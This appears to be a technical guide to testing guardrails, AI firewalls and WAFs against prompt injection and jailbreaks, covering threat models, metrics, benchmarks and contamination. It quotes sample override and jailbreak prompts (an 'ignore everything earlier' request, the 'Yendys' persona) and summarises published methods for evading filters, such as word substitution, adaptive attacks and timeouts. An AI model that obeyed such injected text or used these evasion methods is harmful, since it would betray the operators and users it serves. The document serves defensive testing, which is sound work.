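# Testing AI guardrails and web application firewalls against attacks on language-model applications

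## What guardrails, AI firewalls and web application firewalls inspect

A guardrail is a filter outside the main model of a language-model application. It inspects the text that goes into or comes out of the model, and can block it. The text may be a user's message, a document the application has retrieved, the model's answer, or a tool call, which is a command the model issues to other software (to refund an order, for example). Companies add guardrails to chatbots and software agents because a large language model (LLM) sometimes follows instructions from people who have no authority over it, produces content its developer meant it to refuse, or reveals confidential data.

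An AI firewall is a guardrail that a vendor sells as a network or gateway product, placed in the path of the application's traffic. A web application firewall (WAF) is an older, more general product that inspects web requests for known attacks on websites, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form field. The categories overlap because some vendors have added detection of attacks on language models to their existing WAFs.

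To test whether an attacker can get past a filter, a tester first has to find out which text reaches it. A filter that receives only user messages will miss an attack in a retrieved document, however well it detects attacks in messages.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, it ranks first on the 2026 list of risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a community body for application security. Direct prompt injection comes from the user. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a harmless example. A user overrides a bank's instructions to its assistant by telling it to ignore everything earlier, saying it is a professional chef and asking how to bake a pizza.

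Indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and the person using the application may not know it is there. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiters' system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system and only writes a file that the system later processes.

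A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields filter gives the example of a user who tells the model that it must now be a chatbot named Yendys, which has no limitations. An injection usually works against the instructions of whoever built the application, though one message can be both an injection and a jailbreak. The pizza request is only an injection, because models aren't trained to refuse requests about pizza.

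Vendors classify these attacks differently. Microsoft groups direct injection and jailbreaks as "user prompt attacks" and calls indirect injection a "document attack". AWS separates jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's instructions), and defines all three as things a user types. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an API that lets customers run each check separately. So two vendors' detection rates for "prompt injection" may cover quite different attacks.

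### One request through a customer-service assistant

An online shop might have an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The message leaves the browser as a web request, and the WAF receives it first. The WAF has the request's address, headers and body. The body normally holds the new message and sometimes the earlier conversation. The WAF can reject the request, log it, or challenge the sender to show they are not a bot. It does not have the developer's instructions or the shop's documents, because the application adds those later.

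Even the customer's own text can go unscanned. According to *AI Security for Apps*, Cloudflare's WAF runs its language-model detections only on requests in JSON format sent to addresses labeled for LLM traffic. They would miss a PDF sent as an ordinary file upload. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists a field that records whether the WAF found a prompt in the request, which lets a tester distinguish an attack that the detector judged harmless from one that it never examined.

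A WAF without such additions has less information to work with. If it inspects responses, it can still find a US Social Security number by matching the fixed format, although Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails* says it cannot. Red Hat's other claim, that a WAF cannot tell whether a prompt attempts an injection, is fair.

Next the application checks who the customer is and starts to build the prompt from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. Ordinary program code at this stage can refuse a request for reasons unavailable to a language filter, for instance because the order belongs to someone else. Retrieval then adds the returns policy, the order record and perhaps some reviews of the lamp. From this point the prompt can contain text that neither the shop nor the customer wrote. A filter here can drop one suspect review and let the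 rest through.

A guardrail that the application calls just before the model could inspect the whole assembled prompt, but the developer decides which parts it receives. The shop's own instructions ("you are a polite assistant for a lighting shop") look much like an attempt to assign the model a new role, so AWS has developers put tags around the user's part and checks only that part for prompt attacks. On the two operations that call a model directly, InvokeModel and its streaming variant, text without tags gets no prompt-attack check, so a tester who forgets the tags will measure a detection rate of zero regardless of how good the classifier is. Microsoft's Prompt Shields similarly looks for document attacks in user input and tool responses only at the points the developer has switched on. At each point, the developer also chooses whether to block an attack or only annotate it.

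According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer gets a stock message if the guardrail blocks the input. Otherwise the model generates an answer, and an output check can replace it or mask parts of it. AWS's *Create your guardrail* states that the content filters do not check the reasoning some models write out before they answer. Some research guardrails read a model's internal states while it computes, but a shop that rents its model over the internet cannot use them because it has no access to those states.

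An output check can catch a jailbreak even when the prompt looked innocent, because a successful jailbreak has to produce forbidden content. Attackers try to evade the check by asking for encoded output, and Microsoft lists such requests among the attacks its filter covers. Output checks help less against prompt injection, because the text the attacker wants may be harmless in itself, such as a pizza recipe or "your refund is on its way".

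A filter can also inspect the tool call. The model requests the refund with a structured command that names the tool, the order and the amount, and the filter can block that command before any money moves. But the command for a £40 refund looks the same whether the customer's complaint or a planted review prompted it. For this reason, David C wants designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He repeats a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. After the tool runs, its result goes back to the model as new text, which may also contain an injection.

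Filters also differ in how much of a conversation they receive. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes filters that examine a single message from filters that follow a whole session, because some attacks build up over several turns that look harmless one at a time. Meiri, who works for the network company Akamai, similarly reports from research on more than 170 assistants that attackers may first ask what tools and permissions an assistant has, then use the answers to write a targeted attack. Akamai is about to sell a detector for such questions, but the limits of examining single messages don't depend on that product.

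### Why SQL injection has a grammar and prompt injection does not

Applications query databases in SQL. Suppose the shop looks up an order by placing whatever the customer types between two quotation marks in a ready-made query. An attacker who types a quotation mark can end the value early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The attack works only if the input changes the structure of the query, which SQL's formal grammar defines exactly. A program with access to the query can parse it twice, once with a harmless value and once with the customer's input, and compare the structures. A WAF usually doesn't have access to the query, so it approximates this exact test, for example by looking for quotation marks next to database keywords. It can therefore miss attacks and also flag harmless input, since a customer called O'Brien types a quotation mark too.

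Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without relying on the WAF. They send the command and the customer's value to the database separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command. David C argues that language models have no counterpart to this. The developer's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved review reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. He says that training models to prioritise instructions, marking text as data and detecting attacks all reduce the risk, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove it.

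A filter for prompt injection has the same problem. "Send the refund to my other card" is an ordinary request when the account holder types it and an attack when it appears in a product review. The text alone doesn't show who wrote it or what that person is allowed to ask for. A filter can look for signs of an attack, such as a review that addresses an AI assistant, but nobody can list them all. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

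*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection under "instruction injection". The grouping is right about the cause, since in both cases a system treats data as a command. The paper adds that earlier surveys of web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. A filter for SQL injection can rely on both.

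### How the filters decide

Rules, the oldest method, compare the text with a list of words or with a regular expression, which is a formal description of a pattern such as sixteen digits in groups of four. Anyone can read a rule and see why it matched. Rules work well for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and for the signatures of known web attacks. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025) says keyword lists are insufficient for judging the topic of a prompt, because they don't account for context and people can easily get round them.

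Small text classifiers learn from examples. A developer labels texts as attacks or harmless and trains a model on them to score new text. The operator then sets a threshold on the score. Prompt Guard, an open model from Meta, is a small pre-trained language model trained further on safe and unsafe inputs. The injection score in Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* runs from 1 to 99, with lower scores more suspicious. Cloudflare prefers a score to a yes or no because some harmless prompts, such as requests for creative writing, look like injections. A classifier can recognise new phrasing if it resembles the training examples, but it is weaker where it had few examples, particularly in languages that were scarce in its training data. Classic, the more basic of the two tiers in AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, supports only English, French and Spanish.

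The third method uses a language model as a judge, which receives the text with a policy or a list of categories and writes a verdict. Llama Guard 3, another open model from Meta, labels a text safe or unsafe and names the category, and Cloudflare runs it inside its WAF. Other judges first summarise what the user seems to want, or reason step by step before they answer. Wang and colleagues say such judges can detect a wide range of jailbreaks and explain their verdicts, but need much more computation than rules or classifiers. Because a judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, it is exposed by the same missing boundary between instructions and data as the main model.

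### What the checks cost in time and money

Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Rules add almost no delay. Vendors also quote short delays for classifiers. For example, Agent Security Index's product directory, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, reports Lasso Security's claim of under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors, a figure from Lasso's own benchmark.

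Judges are slower, and how a firewall handles one that takes too long affects security. Cloudflare runs its checks in parallel, so the delay is that of the slowest one, and in 2025 it capped each analysis at two seconds. The WAF then proceeds with the checks that have finished, so a prompt that takes too long to analyse can pass without the judge's result. The gateway AISIX is stricter by default and blocks the request if the filter fails or times out. It also splits long texts into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and checks them one after another, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. A retrieved manual of 200,000 characters therefore needs at least 20 calls, which would delay the response by at least four seconds at an assumed fifth of a second per call.

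AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list covers all three methods. AWS bills its classifier by the text unit of up to 1,000 characters and language models by the token. The last column below gives the calculated cost for 1,000 messages of 1,000 characters each, assuming 250 tokens for each message, 500 for the judge's policy and 100 for its verdict.

| Filter | List price in US East regions | Cost of 1,000 messages |
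|---|---|---|
| Word lists and regular expressions | free | $0 |
| Prompt-attack classifier, called separately | $0.08 per 1,000 text units | $0.08 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small judge model from OpenAI | $0.07 per million tokens in, $0.20 out | about $0.07 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, its larger sibling | $0.15 in, $0.60 out | about $0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, as judge | $5.50 in, $33.00 out | about $7.40 |

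The small judge costs the buyer no more than the classifier, though it surely needs more computing. Using a large general model as the judge costs roughly a hundred times as much as using a specialised one. The gap grows if the large model reasons at length, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. When the guardrail blocks an input, AWS does not charge for the main model.

### Products of each kind

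The products below are examples, not recommendations, and the last column follows their makers' descriptions.

| Product | Kind | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | guardrail | user prompts, third-party documents, tool responses |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | guardrail | prompts and responses |
| AI Guardrails (F5) | guardrail | prompts, outputs, agents' actions and tool calls |
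| Firewall for AI (Akamai) | AI firewall | prompts and responses |
| AI Security for Apps (Cloudflare) | WAF with AI detection | incoming prompts |

A product's name is not a reliable sign of which kind it is. Cloudflare's product was called Firewall for AI until the company renamed it, and it works only with Cloudflare's WAF switched on. In 2025 Cloudflare planned to add checks on model responses, but its August 2026 documentation still describes scans of incoming requests. Akamai's *Firewall for AI* runs either at the edge of Akamai's network or as a service that the application calls. When it runs as a service, it inspects only what the application sends it, like any other guardrail. Check Point's *GenAI Security* is another addition to an existing WAF.

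Testers also need to record the date of each test. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails without any action by the customer, so an earlier result may not describe the current filter, even if its name is unchanged. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

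## Defining the attacker, the system under test and what counts as a bypass

The claim that a filter "blocks prompt injection" is too vague to test. If an attack gets through, the vendor can answer that it was a jailbreak rather than prompt injection, that it arrived in a document the filter never received, or that the customer chose the wrong threshold. To rule out such answers, a tester writes down the attacker's goal, entry point, knowledge and number of attempts, along with the filter's configuration, before sending the first attack.

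### A claim that can fail

A testable claim about the online shop's assistant might read as follows. An attacker posts product reviews to get the assistant to refund other people's orders to the attacker's card. The attacker knows which guardrail the shop uses, but sees only whether the money arrives. They may post up to 20 reviews for each order. The guardrail runs at the vendor's default threshold, checks retrieved documents and blocks whatever it flags. Under these conditions, the assistant issues a wrongful refund for at most 2 of 100 orders.

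If three refunds go through, the claim is false. The claim is much narrower than the slogan because it doesn't cover customers who type an injection themselves, or reviews that make the assistant insult people.

Testers need to state the attacker's goal because some goals are much easier to reach than others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and largely kept the measure of success originally used for each. Against one defence, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Other tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, where the attacker tries to make the agent take a harmful action such as deleting a file. Nasr and colleagues warn that, because the measures of success differ, their results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

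The attacker's goal also determines how the tester checks for success. If the goal is a refund, the tester checks whether one appears in the shop's test payment system. If the goal is a jailbreak, a person or another model has to judge the reply, and attacks can fool a judging model much as they fool a filter. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

### What the attacker can see

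Attackers differ in what they learn from each attempt, and a test should give its attacker the same information a real attacker would get. The table lists four levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker learns from an attempt | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | nothing | someone who hides an instruction in a CV or web page and never sees the result |
| Block or allow only | whether the filter blocked the text | a user of a public chatbot who gets either an answer or a stock refusal |
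| Scores | how suspicious the filter found the text | a customer of the same vendor whose account shows scores, or an insider who can read the logs |
| Full weights | everything the filter computes | anyone, if the filter is an open model such as Prompt Guard |

Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Nasr and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers who have the model's weights, and call an attacker who sees only scores "black-box". In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) call a filter white-box if it returns confidence scores. It is therefore safer to check what information the attacker received than to rely on the label.

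Hiding a filter's scores gives limited protection, because an attacker can use another filter's scores instead. Hackett and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which returns only a label, by replacing or altering individual words. They used the scores of an open filter from the company Protect AI to find which words mattered most, then sent the altered text to Microsoft's filter. With 476 prompt injections, seven of eight methods evaded Microsoft's filter more often than before, and the largest gain was about 10 percentage points (from 61.3% to 71.6%). Their jailbreak results are weaker evidence because that set had only 78 prompts, and the largest change for any method was three prompts.

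An attacker's knowledge of the filter's design is separate from the feedback the attacker receives. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of this knowledge by attacking MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless summarising request in place of the user's. If both runs issue the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. An automated attacker with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With knowledge of how MELON worked, the attacker found injections that behaved differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

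Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system. The person who plants a review may not know today which filter the shop has bought, but a shop that relies on this needs to keep its supplier secret. A tester who has time for only one condition should assume that the attacker knows the design, since this gives the more cautious result.

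More access to the target does not always make an attack stronger. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack: those that need no access to the target, those in which a second language model revises the text after seeing the target's outputs, and those that use the target's weights to calculate which tokens to choose. The attacks that used the weights succeeded less than 2% of the time in a complete application, even though the researchers had optimised them against the same model that the application ran. The attacks that revised text using only the outputs remained effective. A tester who has the weights should therefore still run the attacks that don't need them.

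The number of attempts matters most when the attacker gets feedback, and the section on adaptive attacks covers how to set it.

### Default or tuned settings

Microsoft lets customers configure the severity levels of its content filter and tells them to do their own testing. It also warns that their API settings and application design might affect what the filter does. A result for "Microsoft's filter" is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used in the test.

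A test at default settings shows what a buyer gets without configuring the product, while a test at tuned settings shows what the product can do once someone has adapted it to a particular application. Both are useful, and SecureIQLab, a company that tests security products, has its own rule on default configurations. Mixing the two in one comparison is a problem, for example if a vendor tunes its own filter but runs its competitors' filters at default settings. Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors for *PIDS-Bench* and set their thresholds on validation data, but ran the off-the-shelf detectors at their built-in thresholds. Because of this difference, they compare detectors only within each group.

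Anyone who tunes a filter should tune and test it on different attacks. They should also report the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate.

*AttackEval* (2026), a study of attack effectiveness, is a useful model for describing the system under test. Its target is an assistant instructed to answer only questions about email. The study runs that assistant with no defence, then with a list of forbidden phrases, then with added patterns for role play and disguised text, and finally with an analysis of the message's intent. Because the assistant stays the same, a reader can see how much each layer adds.

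For a commercial product, the description should include the date, tier and threshold, where the filter inspects text, the time limit for its checks, and whether it blocks or only annotates. The description should also name the main model and give its instructions.

Testers also need to record other controls, since these can stop an attack that the guardrail missed. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's calls to tools and checks each one against written rules. If a rule forbids refunds to a new card, the attack on the shop fails even if the guardrail misses it. A tester who wants to judge the guardrail therefore has to log which control stopped each attack, or repeat the run with the rule switched off.

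### The filter alone or the whole application

A tester can send attacks straight to the filter and record its verdicts, or send them to the complete application and see whether the attacker gets what they want.

Shire and Kim argue for testing the filter alone. Whether an attack does harm depends partly on the main model, so an end-to-end result reflects both how well the filter detects attacks and how readily the model follows them. Common end-to-end benchmarks also do little to measure how often the filter blocks harmless messages, even though a customer whose message is blocked loses the service. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector labels it harmless, and measure nothing after that point.

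The approach works only if the filter receives the kind of text it will inspect in use. A detector for agents reads tool outputs such as order records and search results, while many benchmarks consist of short prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) replays an agent's correct tool calls to collect realistic harmless outputs and uses a related replay to collect injected ones. It also reports how many whole tasks the detector blocks, because an agent may not be able to finish its task if the detector drops a tool output it needs.

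Yin and colleagues show that a test of one component can leave out steps an attack must first get through. They studied attacks hidden in product descriptions to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. Earlier researchers had placed the altered description directly in the model's input, but in a real shop, a search engine first has to find the product. Yin and colleagues built a system in which the search returns ten products, a language model reorders them and passes on five, and the assistant recommends three.

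The added text changed how well the descriptions matched the customer's search. When the researchers attacked the product in tenth place, about a fifth of the altered descriptions dropped out before any language model read them, rising to about four in ten for attacks that add a fixed command to the description. The reordering step helped the attacks, because the injection also worked on the model that did the reordering. In a separate comparison that skipped the search, it raised success by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The attacks that still worked in the complete system succeeded an average of 13.8% less often than in the older tests. Their absolute success rates would probably be lower in many real shops, since the researchers chose a model known to be highly vulnerable.

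Testing the filter alone is a quicker way to choose between filters or set a threshold, and the results are easier to interpret. A company deciding whether its assistant is safe enough to issue refunds also needs the end-to-end test.

### One system with a 20% miss rate and a 3% bypass rate

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to the shop's assistant. The input filter misses 200 of them. The model complies with 80 of those and refuses or ignores the other 120. An output filter then catches 50 of the 80 harmful replies, so 30 attacks succeed.

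| Stage | Attacks left | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tester sends the attacks | 1,000 | 100% |
| Input filter misses them | 200 | 20% |
| Model complies | 80 | 8% |
| Output filter misses the reply | 30 | 3% |

The input filter has a miss rate of 20%, and the application has an end-to-end bypass rate of 3%. Most of that reduction comes from the model, though a vendor might advertise the 3% as its own achievement. If the shop changes to a model that complies with 160 of the 200 missed attacks, and the output filter still catches five in eight, 60 attacks succeed. The bypass rate doubles to 6% although neither filter has become worse.

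The tester also needs to run the same attacks without the filters. If the unprotected model complies with 400 of the 1,000 attacks, the filters have reduced successful attacks from 40% to 3%. If it complies with only 90, the filters have reduced them from 9% to 3%, and the shop may decide that reduction isn't worth the delay and false positives.

Published "attack success rates" may refer to different rows of the table. Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful if the filter labels it benign, which makes their figure a miss rate. They ran some checks that their altered prompts still worked on a model, but say this needs more rigorous measurement. *PIArena* (2026) counts the cases in which the model completes the attacker's task, such as promoting some content, as judged by another model. *PVDetector* (2026) looks for standard refusal phrases at the start of the reply. This takes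 little computation but is crude, because a reply that neither refuses nor obeys can count as a success.

Multiplying the miss rate by the share of attacks that work on the unprotected model gives the bypass rate only if the filter misses effective and ineffective attacks equally often. In the example, 20% times 40% gives the 8% in the third row, but anywhere from none to all of the same 200 misses could be attacks that work on the unprotected model.

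*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) found that detectors can differ sharply in this respect. The study tested five detectors that read a model's internal states, using 2,000 injections for each of two open models and the same 1,000 harmless texts for both. An injection counted as successful only if the reply visibly carried out what the attacker asked, so quoting the injection or warning about it didn't count. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

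On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the detector PIShield scored 0.898 for injections that failed and 0.637 for injections that succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 for failed injections and 0.949 for successful ones. Their scores over all attacks were almost the same (0.793 and 0.794), so a buyer who saw only those would miss that Attention Tracker is much better at detecting the injections that succeed. Gupta and Tembey adapted the detectors to a common format, so the exact scores may not hold for the original versions.

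### GuardrailAgent's separate rates

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for the stages of a defence against jailbreaks. An input agent compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and with summaries of attack strategies, and an output agent compares the model's reply with known harmful replies. In the main test against the model ChatGLM3-6B, the input agent flagged 93.1% of the jailbreaks, and at least one of the two agents flagged 93.9%. The remaining 6.1% may not all be bypasses, since the model may have refused some of them.

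Chang and colleagues tested how the output filter performs when it is needed by keeping only the jailbreaks that had produced an unsafe reply from the unguarded model. On this subset, they measured the input miss rate, the share of jailbreaks that pass the input filter, and the output detection rate, the share of those missed jailbreaks that the output filter catches. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

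| Defence | Input miss rate | Output detection rate | Passes both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% |

GuardrailAgent's input miss rate is twice as high on jailbreaks that work as on the full set (13.7% against 6.9%). As with PIShield, the overall detection rate (93.1%) therefore overstates how well the defence detects attacks that work. The output agent adds little, since it catches fewer than one in six of the attacks that reach it.

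Comparing output detection rates between defences can be misleading. AutoDefense has no input filter, so it checked the replies to all the jailbreaks in the same test, and it caught 47.3% of the harmful ones. GuardrailAgent's output agent checked only the replies to jailbreaks that its input agent had missed, which are presumably the harder ones.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues took 1,440 jailbreaks and replaced words with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the stored examples. Of these, 232 (16.1%) got past the comparison with known jailbreaks, 48 (3.3%) got past the whole input agent and 20 (1.4%) made the model comply. The original jailbreaks had done better, with 6.9% passing the input agent and 4.9% making the model comply, possibly because the rewording weakened them. The attack was designed to defeat only the comparison with known jailbreaks, so the low rates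 don't show how GuardrailAgent would do against an attack on all of its parts.

Chang and colleagues chose target models with weak safety training, which makes the guardrail's effect easier to see. A company with a stronger model should expect fewer end-to-end bypasses when its guardrail misses the same attacks.

### Attacks that go around the filter

All these rates assume that the text reaches the filter and that the application acts on the filter's verdict. *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), an episode of the software-testing podcast AI in Testing Daily, offers a checklist of cases where this assumption fails. It gives no measurements, but a tester can try each case on a test copy of the application.

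- Calls that reach the model without the filter. The shop might have a nightly job that summarises reviews and calls the model directly, because a developer wrote it before the company bought the guardrail. The tester lists every account and program with permission to use the model, then tries to call it from each one without going through the gateway. The calls should fail.
- Tool actions that no filter inspects. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), its guardrails can now check the inputs of every call that goes through its agent gateway, and the outputs of every authorised action. A tool that the agent reaches by another route would still get no check, so the tester has to attempt a forbidden but harmless action with each tool.
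- Replies that the filter blocks after the customer has seen part of them. Many assistants display their answers word by word. If the output filter reaches its verdict only at the end, the customer may already have read somebody else's address by the time the page replaces it with an apology. The tester should record what the server sends to the browser, and count the attack as a bypass if the secret was in it.
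- Filters that time out or return an error. Products differ in whether they then block the text or let it through. The tester makes the filter unavailable in the middle of a conversation, then makes it too slow, and checks that the application stops safely and logs the failure. Very long inputs belong in this test, since an attacker can send them without any access to the filter. Blocking on a timeout has a price too, because anyone who can slow the filter down can then put the assistant out of service.

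AI in Testing Daily recommends combining a blocked message, a blocked reply and an unauthorised tool call in one conversation, to see whether the application recovers properly after each. It also suggests running the filter in log-only mode before switching on blocking. This lets a company count false positives without annoying customers, but the filter stops no attacks in that mode. The end-to-end test therefore has to run with blocking on, in the configuration that customers will use.

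## Building the attack set and the harmless set

A filter's measured detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester collects. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran Protect AI's prompt-injection detector on several kinds of attack. The detector flagged every attempt to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but only 8.0% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. A tester could report almost any detection rate for the same filter by changing the mix of these four kinds. The choice of harmless prompts affects the false-positive rate just as much.

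### Where the attacks come from

Public benchmarks are free, and you can compare your results on them with other people's. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that each benchmark covers only part of the problem. The table lists some that Fomin, of the security company Zenity, used in his study.

| Public set | What the attacks are | Texts used | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | direct injections | 546 | 37% |
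| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks, many using role play | 2,210 | 91% |
| yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% |
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% |
| InjecAgent | instructions hidden in tool results | 1,054 | 100% |
| LLMail | instructions hidden in emails | 9,998 | 100% |

Two other well-known sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mainly of openly harmful requests, so they belong in the test only if the filter is supposed to judge what a request is about. The tester also has to keep each attack in its original setting. For example, an InjecAgent attack sits inside a tool result, and pasting the injected sentence into the chat box would test direct injection instead.

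An organisation's own logs show what people have tried against its application. The easiest attacks to find are those the current filter blocked, but a set built only from these favours that filter, because it leaves out everything the filter missed. Testers should also read a random sample of the traffic the filter allowed, and trace incidents, such as an improper refund, back to the requests that caused them. Before using the logs, they should replace customers' names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones in the same format.

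Newly written attacks fill the remaining gaps. Their writers can work from the goals and entry points in the test plan, and should try each attack on the unprotected application to check that it has an effect. They should not see the filter's verdicts while they write, because if they keep only the attacks that get through, the test is no longer fixed.

Using a language model can speed up writing the examples but makes them less varied. Shire and Kim used one to produce extra examples of two rare kinds of attack. All three detectors they trained scored higher on the generated texts than on the rest, and Shire and Kim attributed this to the generated texts' more uniform wording.

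Testers usually have to write the most new material for multi-turn and non-English attacks. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee et al., 2026) reports that multi-turn attacks remain particularly hard for guardrails. Testers should count each conversation as one attack and note the message where its purpose becomes clear. A block before that message may be luck, and a block is too late if the attack has already succeeded, for example by obtaining a refund.

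To test other languages, native speakers can rewrite some of the English attacks so that only the language changes. Comparing separate public sets doesn't isolate the effect of language. Fomin's own detector, which reads a model's internal states, correctly classified 55.8% of the multilingual jailbreaks and 78.6% of WildJailbreak, but the two sets also differ in technique and style.

### Removing duplicates and checking labels

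One popular jailbreak may appear in 50 slightly different versions. If all 50 stay in the test, a filter that recognises that jailbreak is credited with 50 detections for it, and the result looks more precise than it is.

Exact copies are easy to delete once the tester has standardized capitalization and spacing. To find near-copies, Shire and Kim compared how often short sequences of characters occur in each pair of texts. They used a cut-off of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the sequences occur in the same proportions. This method misses attacks that have been thoroughly reworded. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can find more of those, and a person can then read the closest pairs. When Fomin checked his collection this way, he found that 10.5% of it consisted of exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless texts.

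The tester should keep some near-duplicates, such as a review containing an injection and the same review without it, because together they show whether the filter reacts to the injection or to the review. When checking indirect attacks for duplicates, the tester should compare the injected text separately from the document around it. Otherwise two different attacks in the same long manual look like duplicates, and one attack copied into 20 manuals looks like 20 different attacks.

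Related texts also have to stay together when the data is split into tuning and test sets. Shire and Kim assigned every paraphrase and disguised version of a source text to the same part of their data. Using one version to set the threshold and another to test it will make the result too favourable.

Labelers need a written rule that specifies who sent the text and what that person may ask for. Two people should apply the rule without seeing each other's labels or the filter's results.

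Two labelers each judged 200 of Shire and Kim's 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks. They agreed on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. They agreed on whether a text was about security only 75.5% of the time (kappa 0.53), so a tester should be wary of reporting separate results for such a loosely defined category.

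Wrong labels bias the result against accurate filters because they count correct decisions as errors. Flagging an attack left in the harmless set counts as a false positive, and letting through a harmless text in the attack set counts as a missed attack.

### When a filter has trained on the test

Contamination occurs when a developer trains a filter on the texts that a tester later uses, or on close copies of them. The filter may then recognise those examples but miss new attacks of the same kind.

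Some developers disclose that they trained on a public benchmark. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained their guard model, DARWIN-Guard, on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-blocking, and measured over-blocking on other benchmarks. A buyer who tested DARWIN-Guard on OR-Bench would get a result that understates its over-blocking. If the vendor of a commercial filter doesn't publish its training data, a tester cannot rule out contamination from any public set.

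Test scores can also be inflated, to a lesser degree, when no text is copied between the training and test sets. Fomin trained detectors on 18 datasets and measured their AUROC (guessing scores 0.5). A detector built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn and used for testing. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop in accuracy varied by dataset, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but by only 1.2 points on another.

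A likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a detector could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that this is the cause, and removing the clues he had identified barely changed the overall score.

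A company can easily make the same mistake in its own test. If all the attacks are in product reviews and all the harmless texts are chat messages, a filter that flags every review and no chat messages will get a perfect score. The tester should take both from the same places, in the same format and at similar lengths.

New attacks avoid contamination only until someone uses them. The vendor of a hosted filter may keep the texts it receives and could train the next version on them, so it is sensible to save some attacks for the next test.

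### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, with 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Young sent each prompt once to each model and measured how often the model's verdict matched the prompt's label (refuse or allow).

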